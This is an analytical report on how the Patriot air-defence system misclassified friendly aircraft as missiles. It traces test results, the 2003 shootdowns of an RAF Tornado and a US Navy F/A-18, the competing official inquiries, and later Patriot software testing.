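The test took place at Fort Bliss and White Sands. Soldiers from a reduced Patriot battalion of three batteries were to carry out three 72-hour exercises while real aircraft flew overhead. They were to use semi-automatic mode against aircraft and automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A simulator presented the ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, because real ones could not be flown at the crews. Three crews from each battery would face the same scripted attack in the simulator at least twice, for a total of at least 18 runs. In the live-fire phase, a battery would launch two interceptors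 at two targets.

The planners scheduled 188 flights by "hostile" aircraft and drones but only 28 by friendly aircraft. Even if Patriot had made no errors on the 28 friendly flights, its error rate could still have been as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The hostile flights also tested classification, because the software should not label those aircraft and drones as missiles either. But even 216 flights without an error would have left a possible error rate of up to 1.4%, or more than 500 false labels in the 41,000 sorties of 2003.

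In its annual report for 1998, DOT&E described the 1996 test as successful and did not mention friendly aircraft. It also recorded that the Army had held no dedicated operational test of PAC-3 in fiscal year 1998.

### Simulated shootdowns, 1997 to 2002

Public reports describe three exercises, one of them in 1997, in which Patriot units engaged friendly aircraft without firing real missiles. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, which Boese wrote during the 2003 war, gives most of the detail, citing a spokesperson for Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for joint training. CBS News adds the 1997 exercise and says that the military confirmed the reports of all three.

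| Exercise | Who ran it | Simulated engagements of friendly aircraft | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Not named | Number not given | The military, according to CBS News |
| March 2000 | A joint evaluation, probably under Joint Forces Command | Patriot targeted friendly aircraft on two occasions | Joint Forces Command, to Boese; the military, according to CBS News |
| April 2002 | Probably Joint Forces Command | More than one; number not given | Joint Forces Command, to Boese; the military, according to CBS News |

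CBS News reported that in one of these exercises, a Patriot would have "shot down an entire four-ship formation of F-16's" if its missiles had been real. CBS doesn't give the year, so this may be one of the incidents in the table. Either misclassification or failed identification could explain it, because four jets in formation fly almost the same profile and probably carry the same IFF codes.

The official confirmation makes these exercises strong evidence that Patriot units kept engaging friendly aircraft until a year before the war. They are weaker evidence of misclassification, because neither the spokesperson nor CBS specifies what the crews saw on their screens. The number of incidents also doesn't give an error rate, because Joint Forces Command did not give the number of friendly flights.

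The military may well have the missing information. Joint Forces Command held an annual exercise through its Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team. *Team evaluates combat identification*, by Small and Gresback, describes a later one. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the "enemy" flew Swedish and Israeli jets so that radars would receive realistic echoes. Analysts recorded radio calls, targeting data and the position of every force, then compared them with what operators had seen on their displays. If the team kept similar records in 2000 and 2002, they would show whether Patriot had labelled the friendly jets as aircraft or as missiles. The team briefed the Defense Science Board in October 2003, but the board's full report is classified.

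The Army also ran its own tests in the same years. CSIS dates the Limited User Test of Configuration 3 to between March and June 2000, which overlaps with the joint evaluation of March 2000, but the spokesperson was referring to the joint evaluation when describing the two occasions.

Press accounts of the final tests before the war mainly cover missed intercepts. The Missile Defense Agency's *Patriot PAC-3 Operational Test* (2002) reports that on 16 February 2002 one older PAC-2 interceptor destroyed a full-sized drone aircraft, while another PAC-2 and a new PAC-3 missed smaller targets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, two of the seven PAC-3 interceptors in four operational tests destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch.

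The newspaper used these results in an article about friendly fire, but they have little to do with friendly fire. An interceptor that misses endangers the people it was meant to defend, whereas greater accuracy increases the danger to a misclassified aircraft. UPI's report of radar failures in 1999, at 2.4 times the expected rate, is about equipment reliability and isn't evidence of misclassification either. The Pentagon brought the failures under control in later tests.

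### Philip Coyle's testimony

Philip Coyle, the most senior public witness to the tests, directed operational testing at the Pentagon from 1994 to 2001. He oversaw the tests at a high level and left before the last of them. He told CBS News that pilots had flown real aircraft in the tests while soldiers operated the Patriots, and that the soldiers would have shot down friendly planes if they had been firing real missiles.

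CBS also asked him whether the people running the Patriot programme would have been aware of problems with misidentifying planes. "They certainly should have been," he replied, adding that he believed they were. He said the focus was on hitting the target, and friendly fire did not get the same money or priority. This is an informed opinion, but he did not say who had told whom about the problems.

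Coyle was more cautious about misclassification itself. He told Boese in April 2003 that Patriot's radar was excellent and should be able to distinguish an aeroplane from a missile. He was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly, and he thought an IFF failure was also possible. He mentioned no test in which Patriot had clearly labelled aircraft as missiles, although this was an obvious time to do so if he remembered one and secrecy did not prevent him. His testimony is good evidence that Patriot crews engaged friendly aircraft in tests, but it adds little to Hawley's statement about why they did so.

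He also told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot could not distinguish a missile from an aeroplane, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". The Army could have adopted such rules without knowing what caused the error.

### Jordan and Kuwait before the invasion

The clearest account of an aircraft labelled as a missile before March 2003 comes from a field deployment. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an incident at Camp Virginia in Kuwait weeks before the invasion, shortly after Riggs and his television crew joined a Patriot battalion there. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching a symbol for a ballistic missile coming from Iraq when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers then told the journalists that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F/A-18.

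Riggs was in the room and saw the soldiers react, but he relied on them to identify the target as an F/A-18. Military rules for embedded reporters prevented him from publishing the story at the time. Still, his account gives both the label on the screen and the aircraft said to be behind it, which the exercise reports do not. The same combination, a Navy F/A-18 labelled as a ballistic missile, ended in a death on 2 April.

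A leaked Army briefing, which Riggs quotes, describes false enemy missile tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the invasion. Nobody passed this information on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the Army's reviewers thought that sharing it could have reduced the problem. False tracks are not direct evidence that aircraft were mistaken for missiles, but the briefing shows that one unit had learned to distrust some missile labels before others did.

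In Kuwait, commanders and soldiers told Riggs's team that they had never seen such ghost missiles. One officer wrote daily reports on them, which he said were going to higher command. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for training.

### Who knew?

In his 2007 report, Hawley writes that developers kept looking for technical remedies for unreliable classification, and that the Army assumed operators would compensate for what he calls "known" reliability problems. The fault was therefore familiar enough for the Army to plan around, although nobody had tested how well operators could compensate for it.

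He is less certain about the Army's users, writing that they either were not told or were told and took little effective action. He also says the user community, including training developers and operational units, went along with the developers' lack of urgency about classification accuracy, which implies that some of its members had heard of the problem. Yet users still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. People in one part of the organisation could know about the problem while people in another held that belief.

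There is little public evidence of what senior commanders knew. Joint Forces Command knew of the exercise results, but Boese does not report whether it passed them on to the commanders of Patriot units. A few days before the near miss at Camp Virginia, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence headquarters in the theatre, told Riggs that he was comfortable with Patriot because he had been involved in testing it, and cited "numerous test shots" before the Army decided to field the system. Test shots measure whether interceptors hit their targets, so a commander could know those results well without knowing how often the software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

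## How did misclassification lead to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A battery that correctly labelled a friendly jet as an aircraft would normally have had no reason to shoot at it, even if the jet failed to answer an IFF query. Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets, each of which had appeared on the crew's screen as a kind of missile the crew was allowed to shoot down.

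### The Tornado's return to Kuwait

On its last flight, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of Royal Air Force jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board's findings, ground staff tested the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF before the crew started the engines and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way back, the crew noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission, so its transponder may not have been replying since take-off.

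The Patriot crew near its route were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which relayed their messages and had voice and data links. The crew could not see the wider air picture.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them, and an IFF query brought no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the crew launched. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

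An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, adds that the crew queried the track again before firing one missile. It also says the battery was under "weapons tight", the control status that limits fire to targets positively identified as hostile. This did not protect the Tornado, because a track labelled as an incoming missile counted as hostile.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, and the RAF board gives about one minute for the decision to fire. These figures are compatible, since the three minutes include the interceptor's flight. Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds is hard to reconcile with the board's, unless he was counting only the final step. The board's estimate looks better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements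 from both countries, whereas Hawley gave his figure in passing. A minute is little time to doubt a missile warning, but it is enough for a brief radio call.

Accounts also differ on which type of missile the system reported. Army sources told Riggs that the battery's radar had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the same article he writes that both downed jets appeared as ballistic missiles. The RAF board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley describe an anti-radiation missile, which also fits the self-defence rule the crew used.

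Sources date the shootdown to either 22 or 23 March because some use Greenwich Mean Time and others use Kuwaiti time. The Ministry of Defence puts it at 2348 GMT on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. An official list of deaths and inquests, deposited with UK Parliament (2009), gives 22 March, while Flight International (2004) gives 23 March. Government Executive's date of 24 March is wrong in both time zones.

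### What the RAF board blamed

The board named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause of the loss and listed eight contributory factors, without ranking them:

- The classification criteria reflected anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the Iraqi threat.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft.
- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
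- The battery was operating autonomously, without the wider air picture.
- The battery had not loaded its Mode 1 IFF codes.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The planners of the return route had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or the likely arcs of their missiles.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

Five of the eight factors concern the Patriot battery or the rules it worked under. Another concerns the transponder, which was the British side's responsibility, and the last two concern the planning and orders that were supposed to keep aircraft and batteries apart.

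The crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew their transponder was faulty. The board thought a loss of power was the most likely explanation, and investigators found that the cockpit might not warn of certain power failures. The crew checked their switches, but this could not reveal such a fault. A reply to an actual query would have been a better test. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, recommended that every aircraft answer an IFF query from a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every kind of IFF failure.

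The crew's lack of an air picture may have mattered just as much. The Cove notes that the other Tornado had a working IFF. A crew who knew that two Tornados were returning together, and could see one of them identified as friendly, would have had good reason to question whether the object with it was a missile. The RAF board thought a better view of the wider situation would probably have led the crew to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

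Some early reports blamed the dead airmen. Riggs recalls that the first report to reach another Patriot battery blamed the Tornado's crew, and that later news accounts said they had failed to switch on their IFF. Government Executive repeated a report that the aircraft had missed the zone cleared for friendly flights. The board rejected the claim about the IFF, concluding that the navigator had not turned it off deliberately or by accident. It also found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return.

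The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", The Register (2004) reported. The inquest in October 2006 ended in narrative verdicts, which describe how someone died without choosing a standard category such as accident or unlawful killing. The coroner called Williams's death "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Both can be true, because when an accident requires several failures, correcting any one of them may prevent it.

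### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the engagement software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted to check again before the system engaged anything.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them. The Patriot batteries below were protecting an Army division advancing towards Baghdad. According to Riggs, intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads, and the crews were on high alert.

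US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident that they were all watching the same missile.

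According to Riggs' sources, the crew of the threatened battery, known as Echo, saw a track on their screens with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at their own position. It looked more credible than any of the false tracks they had seen before, and other batteries appeared to be tracking it too.

The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's view, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the software already had a track that qualified as a target and lacked only an available launcher. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without further orders. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or did not remember it under pressure.

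NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Navy officials told White's father that his son had radioed that he saw two missiles launch, and that he tried to evade the interceptors, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

Standby status protected aircraft only until the launchers were ordered to ready. That order removed the last obstacle to firing, so any second check had to come before it. In semi-automatic mode, firing would still have required a separate decision after the launchers were ready. The arrangement commanders chose made preparing to fire and firing a single step, but the person who took that step apparently believed they were still separate.

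Press accounts of Central Command's findings differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post writes that it ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and the launch followed. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account better. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not explain how.

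The crew could also have checked the track by pressing a button to display flight data, which would show whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs' sources say the interceptors had launched before anyone could look. On Alpha Battery's screens, about 100 miles to the south, the track of the other F/A-18 suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers also had orders to launch, but they were farther from the front and had more time. They waited to examine the data and did not fire.

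The agreement among the reports was weaker evidence than it seemed to the operators, who grew more confident as the reports came in. The command centre worked from the batteries' tracks, so its view was not an additional observation. The two batteries had separate radars, but they ran the same kind of software and were exposed to similar interference, so both could make the same error. Sharing tracks could then spread that error to everyone who relied on them.

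### Was there a missile track, or a mislabelled jet?

Hawley believes the ballistic missile track was false, in which case the interceptors would have been heading for an empty point in the sky. To explain why they hit a jet, he infers that an interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile. He presents this as what he has come to believe in retrospect and does not cite a recording of the interceptor's flight.

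The inference depends on the type of interceptor. Hawley describes the PAC-3. The older PAC-2 relies on the ground radar and is less able to find a different target by itself. The Defense Science Board says that PAC-2 missiles handled most of the war's engagements, but does not say which type hit White's aircraft.

In Central Command's simpler account, as summarised by the Washington Post, the batteries detected the plane itself and mistook it for a missile. The Defense Science Board likewise describes an aircraft that Patriot classified as an attacking ballistic missile. Riggs' story partly supports this version, because his sources mention two suspicious tracks and two F/A-18s were in the air. If each track belonged to one of the jets, the system had mislabelled White's aircraft or corrupted its track, and an interceptor guided to that track could have reached him without any accident.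 But Riggs' sources may not have listed every track on the screens.

The evidence needed to explain the shootdowns may not exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and soldiers complained that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board writes that there is often too little data on these incidents to establish their exact causes. It was still hearing a further assessment of the F/A-18 case in March 2004, eleven months after the shootdown.

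Investigators also disagreed about whether to discipline the tactical director. An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. When Central Command published its findings, a spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

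### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says that US forces had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. Within about the previous two days, Patriot had destroyed a Tornado that its software had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

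Government Executive reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar mistakenly identified the F-16 as an enemy. The Los Angeles Times describes the radar lock as preparation for firing. Neither mentions the system labelling the F-16 as a missile. The incident therefore looks more like mistaken identity on both sides than a misclassification, although nobody has published what the Patriot's screens showed.

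### Where the inquiries differ

| Inquiry | Case | Main explanation | View of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board of inquiry | Tornado | Eight contributory factors, including broad missile criteria and a silent transponder | They complied with the self-defence rules |
| US Central Command | Tornado | The transponder failed, and Patriot misidentified the aircraft as a result | No negligence |
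| US Central Command | F/A-18 | Two batteries and the command centre reinforced one another's mistake | They violated launch-status procedures, but no discipline was warranted |
| Defense Science Board | All three incidents | Poor IFF, no adequate shared air picture, and largely automatic operation | No public finding on individuals |

The American and British accounts differ most clearly over the Tornado. On 14 May 2004, the day the British findings became public, Central Command announced that the jet's transponder failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify it. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) mentions no fault in the Patriot system or its classification criteria. The RAF board also believed that an IFF reply would have saved the aircraft, but it listed the silent transponder as one of eight factors, which also included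 the missile criteria.

Both accounts fit the same sequence of events but differ in what they treat as normal. If every aircraft is supposed to have a working transponder, the fault on the Tornado is what went wrong that night. But some transponders were bound to fail over 41,000 coalition sorties, and a system that turned such a failure into a missile warning was dangerous before the Tornado took off. The second view is more useful for preventing another accident, because repairing one Tornado's power supply does not protect the next aircraft whose transponder fails. The Army's own lessons-learned briefing also supports it. Government Executive quotes the briefing as saying that earlier tests and exercises in the region had shown that positive identification had "too many points of failure".

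IFF is an even weaker explanation for the loss of the F/A-18. Central Command did not say why the batteries mistook White's jet for a missile, and the published accounts do not report a fault in its transponder. If Hawley is right that the track was false, even a working transponder might not have prevented the shootdown.

The Defense Science Board, which examined the air-defence system as a whole, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) worked poorly and that the largely automatic way of operating did not suit the war in Iraq. It also found that the communication links and track-matching needed to give Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships a shared picture were "simply not there", so a Patriot battery was largely on its own.

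The Tornado shootdown fits all three shortfalls, but the F/A-18 case complicates the board's remedies. The board wanted air-defence units to share more information, yet the batteries and the command centre in the F/A-18 case did share their tracks, and became more certain of the same mistake. An outside source, such as an Air Force controller who knew where the Navy's jets were, would have helped more than another Patriot radar. The board also wanted more operator control, but a person in the chain did give an order that night, and it had an effect he apparently did not intend. Adding people would help only if they had different evidence and a decision of their own to make.

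The Army's lessons-learned briefing appeared before any of the inquiries had reported. It recommended running the systems manually and urged units to make every effort to avoid batteries operating on their own.

### What "18% of engagements" measures

The Army's concern about the fratricide rate of 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by American units, led to Hawley's own investigation.

The number correctly describes what happened in those few weeks, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 2.3% to about 52%. There would be a 2.5% chance of two or more fratricides in 11 engagements if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and about the same chance of two or fewer if it were at the top. The assumption that every engagement carried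 the same risk is itself doubtful, because conditions changed during the war. The F/A-18 was lost under a launcher arrangement that did not exist when the Tornado was hit.

The result also depends on what is counted. NBC News cites an official count of 22 Patriot interceptors fired in the war. One hit the Tornado, if The Cove is right, and the battery below White fired two. By that count, three of the 22, or 14%, went towards friendly aircraft.

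A more serious problem is that the denominator includes only targets that Patriot fired on. It omits the thousands of friendly aircraft that batteries tracked and correctly left alone, as well as false missile labels that crews rejected. The 18% is the share of engagements that were mistakes, not the rate at which the software misclassified aircraft. Anyone who reads it as the chance that Patriot would shoot at a passing friendly aircraft will greatly overstate the danger, since two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%.

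Crew restraint also lowered the share of engagements that were mistakes. Alpha Battery held its fire on the second F/A-18. If it had fired, three of 12 engagements would have been mistakes, or 25%. The day after White's death, according to Riggs' sources, Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and so had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft. If Echo and Alpha had engaged all sixteen tracks, 18 of 27 engagements would have been mistakes, or 67%, with no change in how the software classified targets.

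### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence in the war. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the engagement. Hawley does not date the order, but Echo still had authority to shoot the day after the shootdown, which suggests that the order took effect later or had not yet reached the battery.

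Under the new rule, a missile label and a self-defence rule were no longer enough to justify firing, as they had been when a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The rule also involved people with access to the Air Force's own picture of where friendly aircraft were.

But crews might have little time to get the approval. The Arms Control Association, summarising the Army's history of the campaign, reports that they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles. In that time a battery would have had to build a track, contact the controlling authority, get an answer and launch. Hawley considers this impractical for many ballistic missiles and writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

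Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. Luckily, they faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned whether permission to fire would have come quickly enough. Similar restrictions were still in place in January 2017, when Hawley wrote that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot.

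## What have tests of later Patriot software found?

The Army intended PDB-6, its next big software release, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Simulated fratricides were still common when soldiers tested it in 2006. In later ground tests, Patriot misclassified targets with PDB-6.5 in 2008 and did not classify every target properly with PDB-8 in 2015.

Hawley's team evaluated human performance in the PDB-6 test. DOT&E's annual reports, which usually cover Patriot, are the main public source on later builds. The chapters for 2005 to 2009 are all titled *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, after a planned successor that the Pentagon later decided not to field.

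The table combines DOT&E's findings with Hawley's on PDB-6. Developmental tests check the software for faults while it is still being developed, and operational tests have ordinary soldiers use it.

| Build | Date | Kind of test | Finding on classification or wrong engagements | What the Army could not test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | Aug 2006 – Feb 2007 | Operational | Frequent simulated fratricides; mixed results against aircraft and cruise missiles | More than one battery at a time in the simulator |
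| Not named | Dec 2007 | Developmental flight | None, because both targets failed | The improved classification algorithms |
| PDB-6.5 | Nov – Dec 2008 | Developmental, ground | Misclassified targets; wrong engagements and missed ones | Mode 5 IFF |
| PDB-6.5 | Nov 2009 – July 2010 | Operational | Better against some threats, worse against others | Overall performance against aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and anti-radiation missiles |
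| PDB-7 | July 2011 – Mar 2012 | Developmental | Poorer track triangulation between batteries; poor choice of interceptors | No gap reported |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 – Jan 2013 | Operational | Better against some threats, worse against others | Exchange of data with other systems on a realistic scale |
| PDB-8 | July 2015 – July 2016 | Developmental | Did not always classify targets properly; IFF worse than in PDB-7 | An anti-radiation missile target |
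| PDB-8 | Sept 2016 – Nov 2017 | Operational | Engaged all five flight targets; other shortfalls are secret | An aircraft target using countermeasures |
| PDB-8.1 | June 2022 – Oct 2023 | Operational | Nothing public | No gap reported |
| Component Software Build 1.0 | June 2025 | Developmental flight | Classified and destroyed one aircraft-type target | Operational test still to come |

### Simulated fratricides in the PDB-6 test

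DOT&E reported that in the Limited User Test of PDB-6, the Army fed simulated attacks into real Patriot equipment at Fort Bliss, had a unit operate for a sustained period on a nearby range and, in Colorado, checked the system's links with other air defences. The Army also fired at two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target, and Patriot intercepted all three.

The air battles went less well. According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent" and resembled those of 2003. Such conditions, he says, include dropped tracks, lost network connections, and tracks that the computers matched wrongly.

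Each of these can remove information that a crew needs to notice a misclassification, though none is itself a misclassification. If the system drops the track of a friendly jet and then picks the jet up again, the new track may lack the old one's friendly label. If the computers wrongly match two batteries' tracks, a label may end up on the wrong aircraft.

Hawley does not say how many simulated fratricides there were. He thought the test unit was poorly trained, so it is hard to tell how many the software caused. Still, the Army had designed PDB-6 to prevent such losses, and a unit sent to war might be no better trained.

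DOT&E's public report on the test describes "mixed performance" against cruise missiles and aircraft, and says that Patriot worked with other air-defence systems much better than in 2002. It does not mention fratricide, so someone who read only that report would not know that the main problem of 2003 had recurred. The Army then sought approval to release the software.

### The Fire Coordination Center

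The Army also used the PDB-6 test to try out the Fire Coordination Center, an enlarged team inside the battalion's command post. If it worked, the team would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the battery and battalion vans. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. He writes that by adopting the idea, the air-defence branch implicitly recognised that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement safely.

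The centre's staff needed to understand the air situation better than the van crews did, and to decide fast enough to stop a ballistic missile. A larger team can consult more sources, but this takes time.

The test was a poor trial of the idea. The Army had only one hardware-in-the-loop simulator, so only one battery at a time could fight a simulated battle. A battalion-level team is most useful when it has to compare reports from several batteries. The F/A-18 was lost after two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake, and the Army could not recreate that situation with one simulator. Poor training also made it harder to judge what the centre added.

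Hawley still listed the centre among the promising changes to come, along with a later command network for all Army air defence. But he reports no result showing that the centre met either condition, and DOT&E's chapter on the test does not mention it.

### PDB-6.5: "misclassified targets"

The clearest official statement that the error persisted after PDB-6 concerns the developmental tests of PDB-6.5, which the Army ran in late 2008 at White Sands and a software centre in Alabama. Patriot met most of the objectives, but DOT&E reported that in some ground tests it "misclassified targets", engaged targets it should have left alone, failed to engage others, or used too many interceptors.

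DOT&E doesn't say how many targets there were or how many the system misidentified, so the public report can't be used to calculate an error rate. It also doesn't say whether the software labelled aircraft as missiles, as in 2003, labelled missiles as aircraft, or confused one kind of missile with another. Nor does it say what Patriot wrongly engaged, which could have included friendly aircraft, debris, or a missile that was going to land in empty desert.

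The Army could not test Mode 5 IFF in the same trials because the Federal Aviation Administration was worried about air safety. The military equipment could also transmit Mode S signals, which civil air traffic control uses. The Army resolved the concern by disabling the Mode S function, but the ground tests had already gone ahead without Mode 5, so they gave no evidence of whether better IFF would have prevented any of the errors.

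An experiment at Fort Bliss in May 2009 was meant to prepare crews' procedures for the operational test. The Army ran only the stationary part because it lacked money and time. It rewrote 46 of the 102 critical tasks and could not test 18.

The operational test ran from November 2009 to July 2010. By then the Army had a second simulator, so for the first time the battalion's command post received a combined air picture from two batteries under simulated attack. DOT&E found that PDB-6.5 performed better than its predecessor against some types of threat and worse against others. A year later DOT&E rated the system "effective against some threats".

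### What "performance" leaves out

A verdict on Patriot's performance against a type of threat covers how well it detects the target, classifies it, chooses an interceptor and destroys the target. Suppose Patriot correctly classifies 95% of the threats it detects and destroys 80% of those, so that it stops 76% overall. If a new build stops only 72%, the overall figure does not show whether correct classification fell to 90% or the share of correctly classified threats destroyed fell to about 76%.

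DOT&E could not give an overall figure for PDB-6.5 against several threats. Nobody had data on how reliably Patriot's interceptors destroy anti-radiation missiles, and the project office had not run the simulations needed for aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. These gaps concern the last step, destroying the target, so the testers could still have measured how often the software labelled such targets correctly. They may have done so, but DOT&E published no figure for it.

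This chain begins with a real threat, so it doesn't include mistakes about friendly aircraft. When DOT&E reports an improvement against some threats, the risk to friendly aircraft may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### PDB-7 and PDB-8

Test results for PDB-7 were also mixed. DOT&E found that in developmental ground tests, Patriot had trouble with triangulation between batteries, which means locating a target by combining measurements from more than one place. An error in position can lead Patriot to misclassify the target.

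Patriot also sometimes chose an interceptor that was not the preferred one for the target, such as a PAC-3 against an enemy aircraft. DOT&E does not give the cause, which could be a wrong type label or a fault in the rules for choosing interceptors.

In the operational test of 2012–13, DOT&E again found that the system performed better against some threats and worse against others, this time compared with PDB-6.5. Part of the deterioration came from the procedures crews used against some threats, and the Army had not held a thorough trial of procedures before the test. DOT&E had said the same about PDB-6.5.

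DOT&E put the details in a secret report of April 2013. In its public report for 2015, DOT&E warned that the problems found in PDB-7 could also harm PDB-8 if the Army did not correct them.

PDB-8 dealt more directly with the causes of the 2003 shootdowns. The Army wanted it to improve combat identification and Mode 5 IFF and to reduce false tracks. The first results came from ground tests that ended in October 2015 and used mostly simulated targets. DOT&E reported that Patriot did not always "detect, classify, and discriminate targets" properly. Discrimination here usually means picking out a warhead from the debris or decoys around it. DOT&E again gave no numbers or examples of what the system had confused.

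IFF was worse than in PDB-7. The new software sent out too many queries, the same problem that had jammed transponders in tests before 2003. The Army changed the software and planned to check the correction in the operational test, but DOT&E did not state in its public reports on that test whether the correction worked.

In the operational test, Patriot engaged every flight target but had shortfalls in effectiveness that DOT&E kept secret. The following year DOT&E judged PDB-8 comparable to or better than PDB-7 in effectiveness, but noted new problems in how the system and its operators worked together. This was a better verdict than PDB-6.5 or PDB-7 had received, because DOT&E mentioned no threat against which the new build did worse. The verdict does not establish that the software had stopped misclassifying aircraft.

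Even less public information is available on PDB-8.1. DOT&E says that training and the fit between the system and its operators had improved since PDB-8, but that shortfalls remained in reliability and survivability. The public summary does not cover classification or wrong engagements.

### The missing anti-radiation missile

The Army's test plan called for a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, the type that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. The test was meant to check that a battery could defend itself and to show that it could protect a neighbouring system, the longer-range THAAD missile defence. By the end of 2006 the Army had not held the test. It had obtained a suitable target through the Navy but lost it to a higher-priority project.

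A Patriot battery eventually tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile target without firing at it. According to DOT&E, the test revealed errors in the crew's procedures, and the operator classified the target by hand. DOT&E does not explain why the operator did so. The software may have failed to label the target, or the procedure may have called for a manual decision. Either way, the test provides little evidence that the software could recognise such a missile.

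The Army planned a further test for December 2007, in which Patriot would intercept two anti-radiation missile targets. It wanted to verify improvements to the classification algorithms and check the corrected crew procedures. Both targets failed shortly after launch, so the Army learned nothing about the algorithms or the procedures.

Even a successful flight would have shown only that the improved software recognised real anti-radiation missiles, not that it had stopped mistaking aircraft for them.

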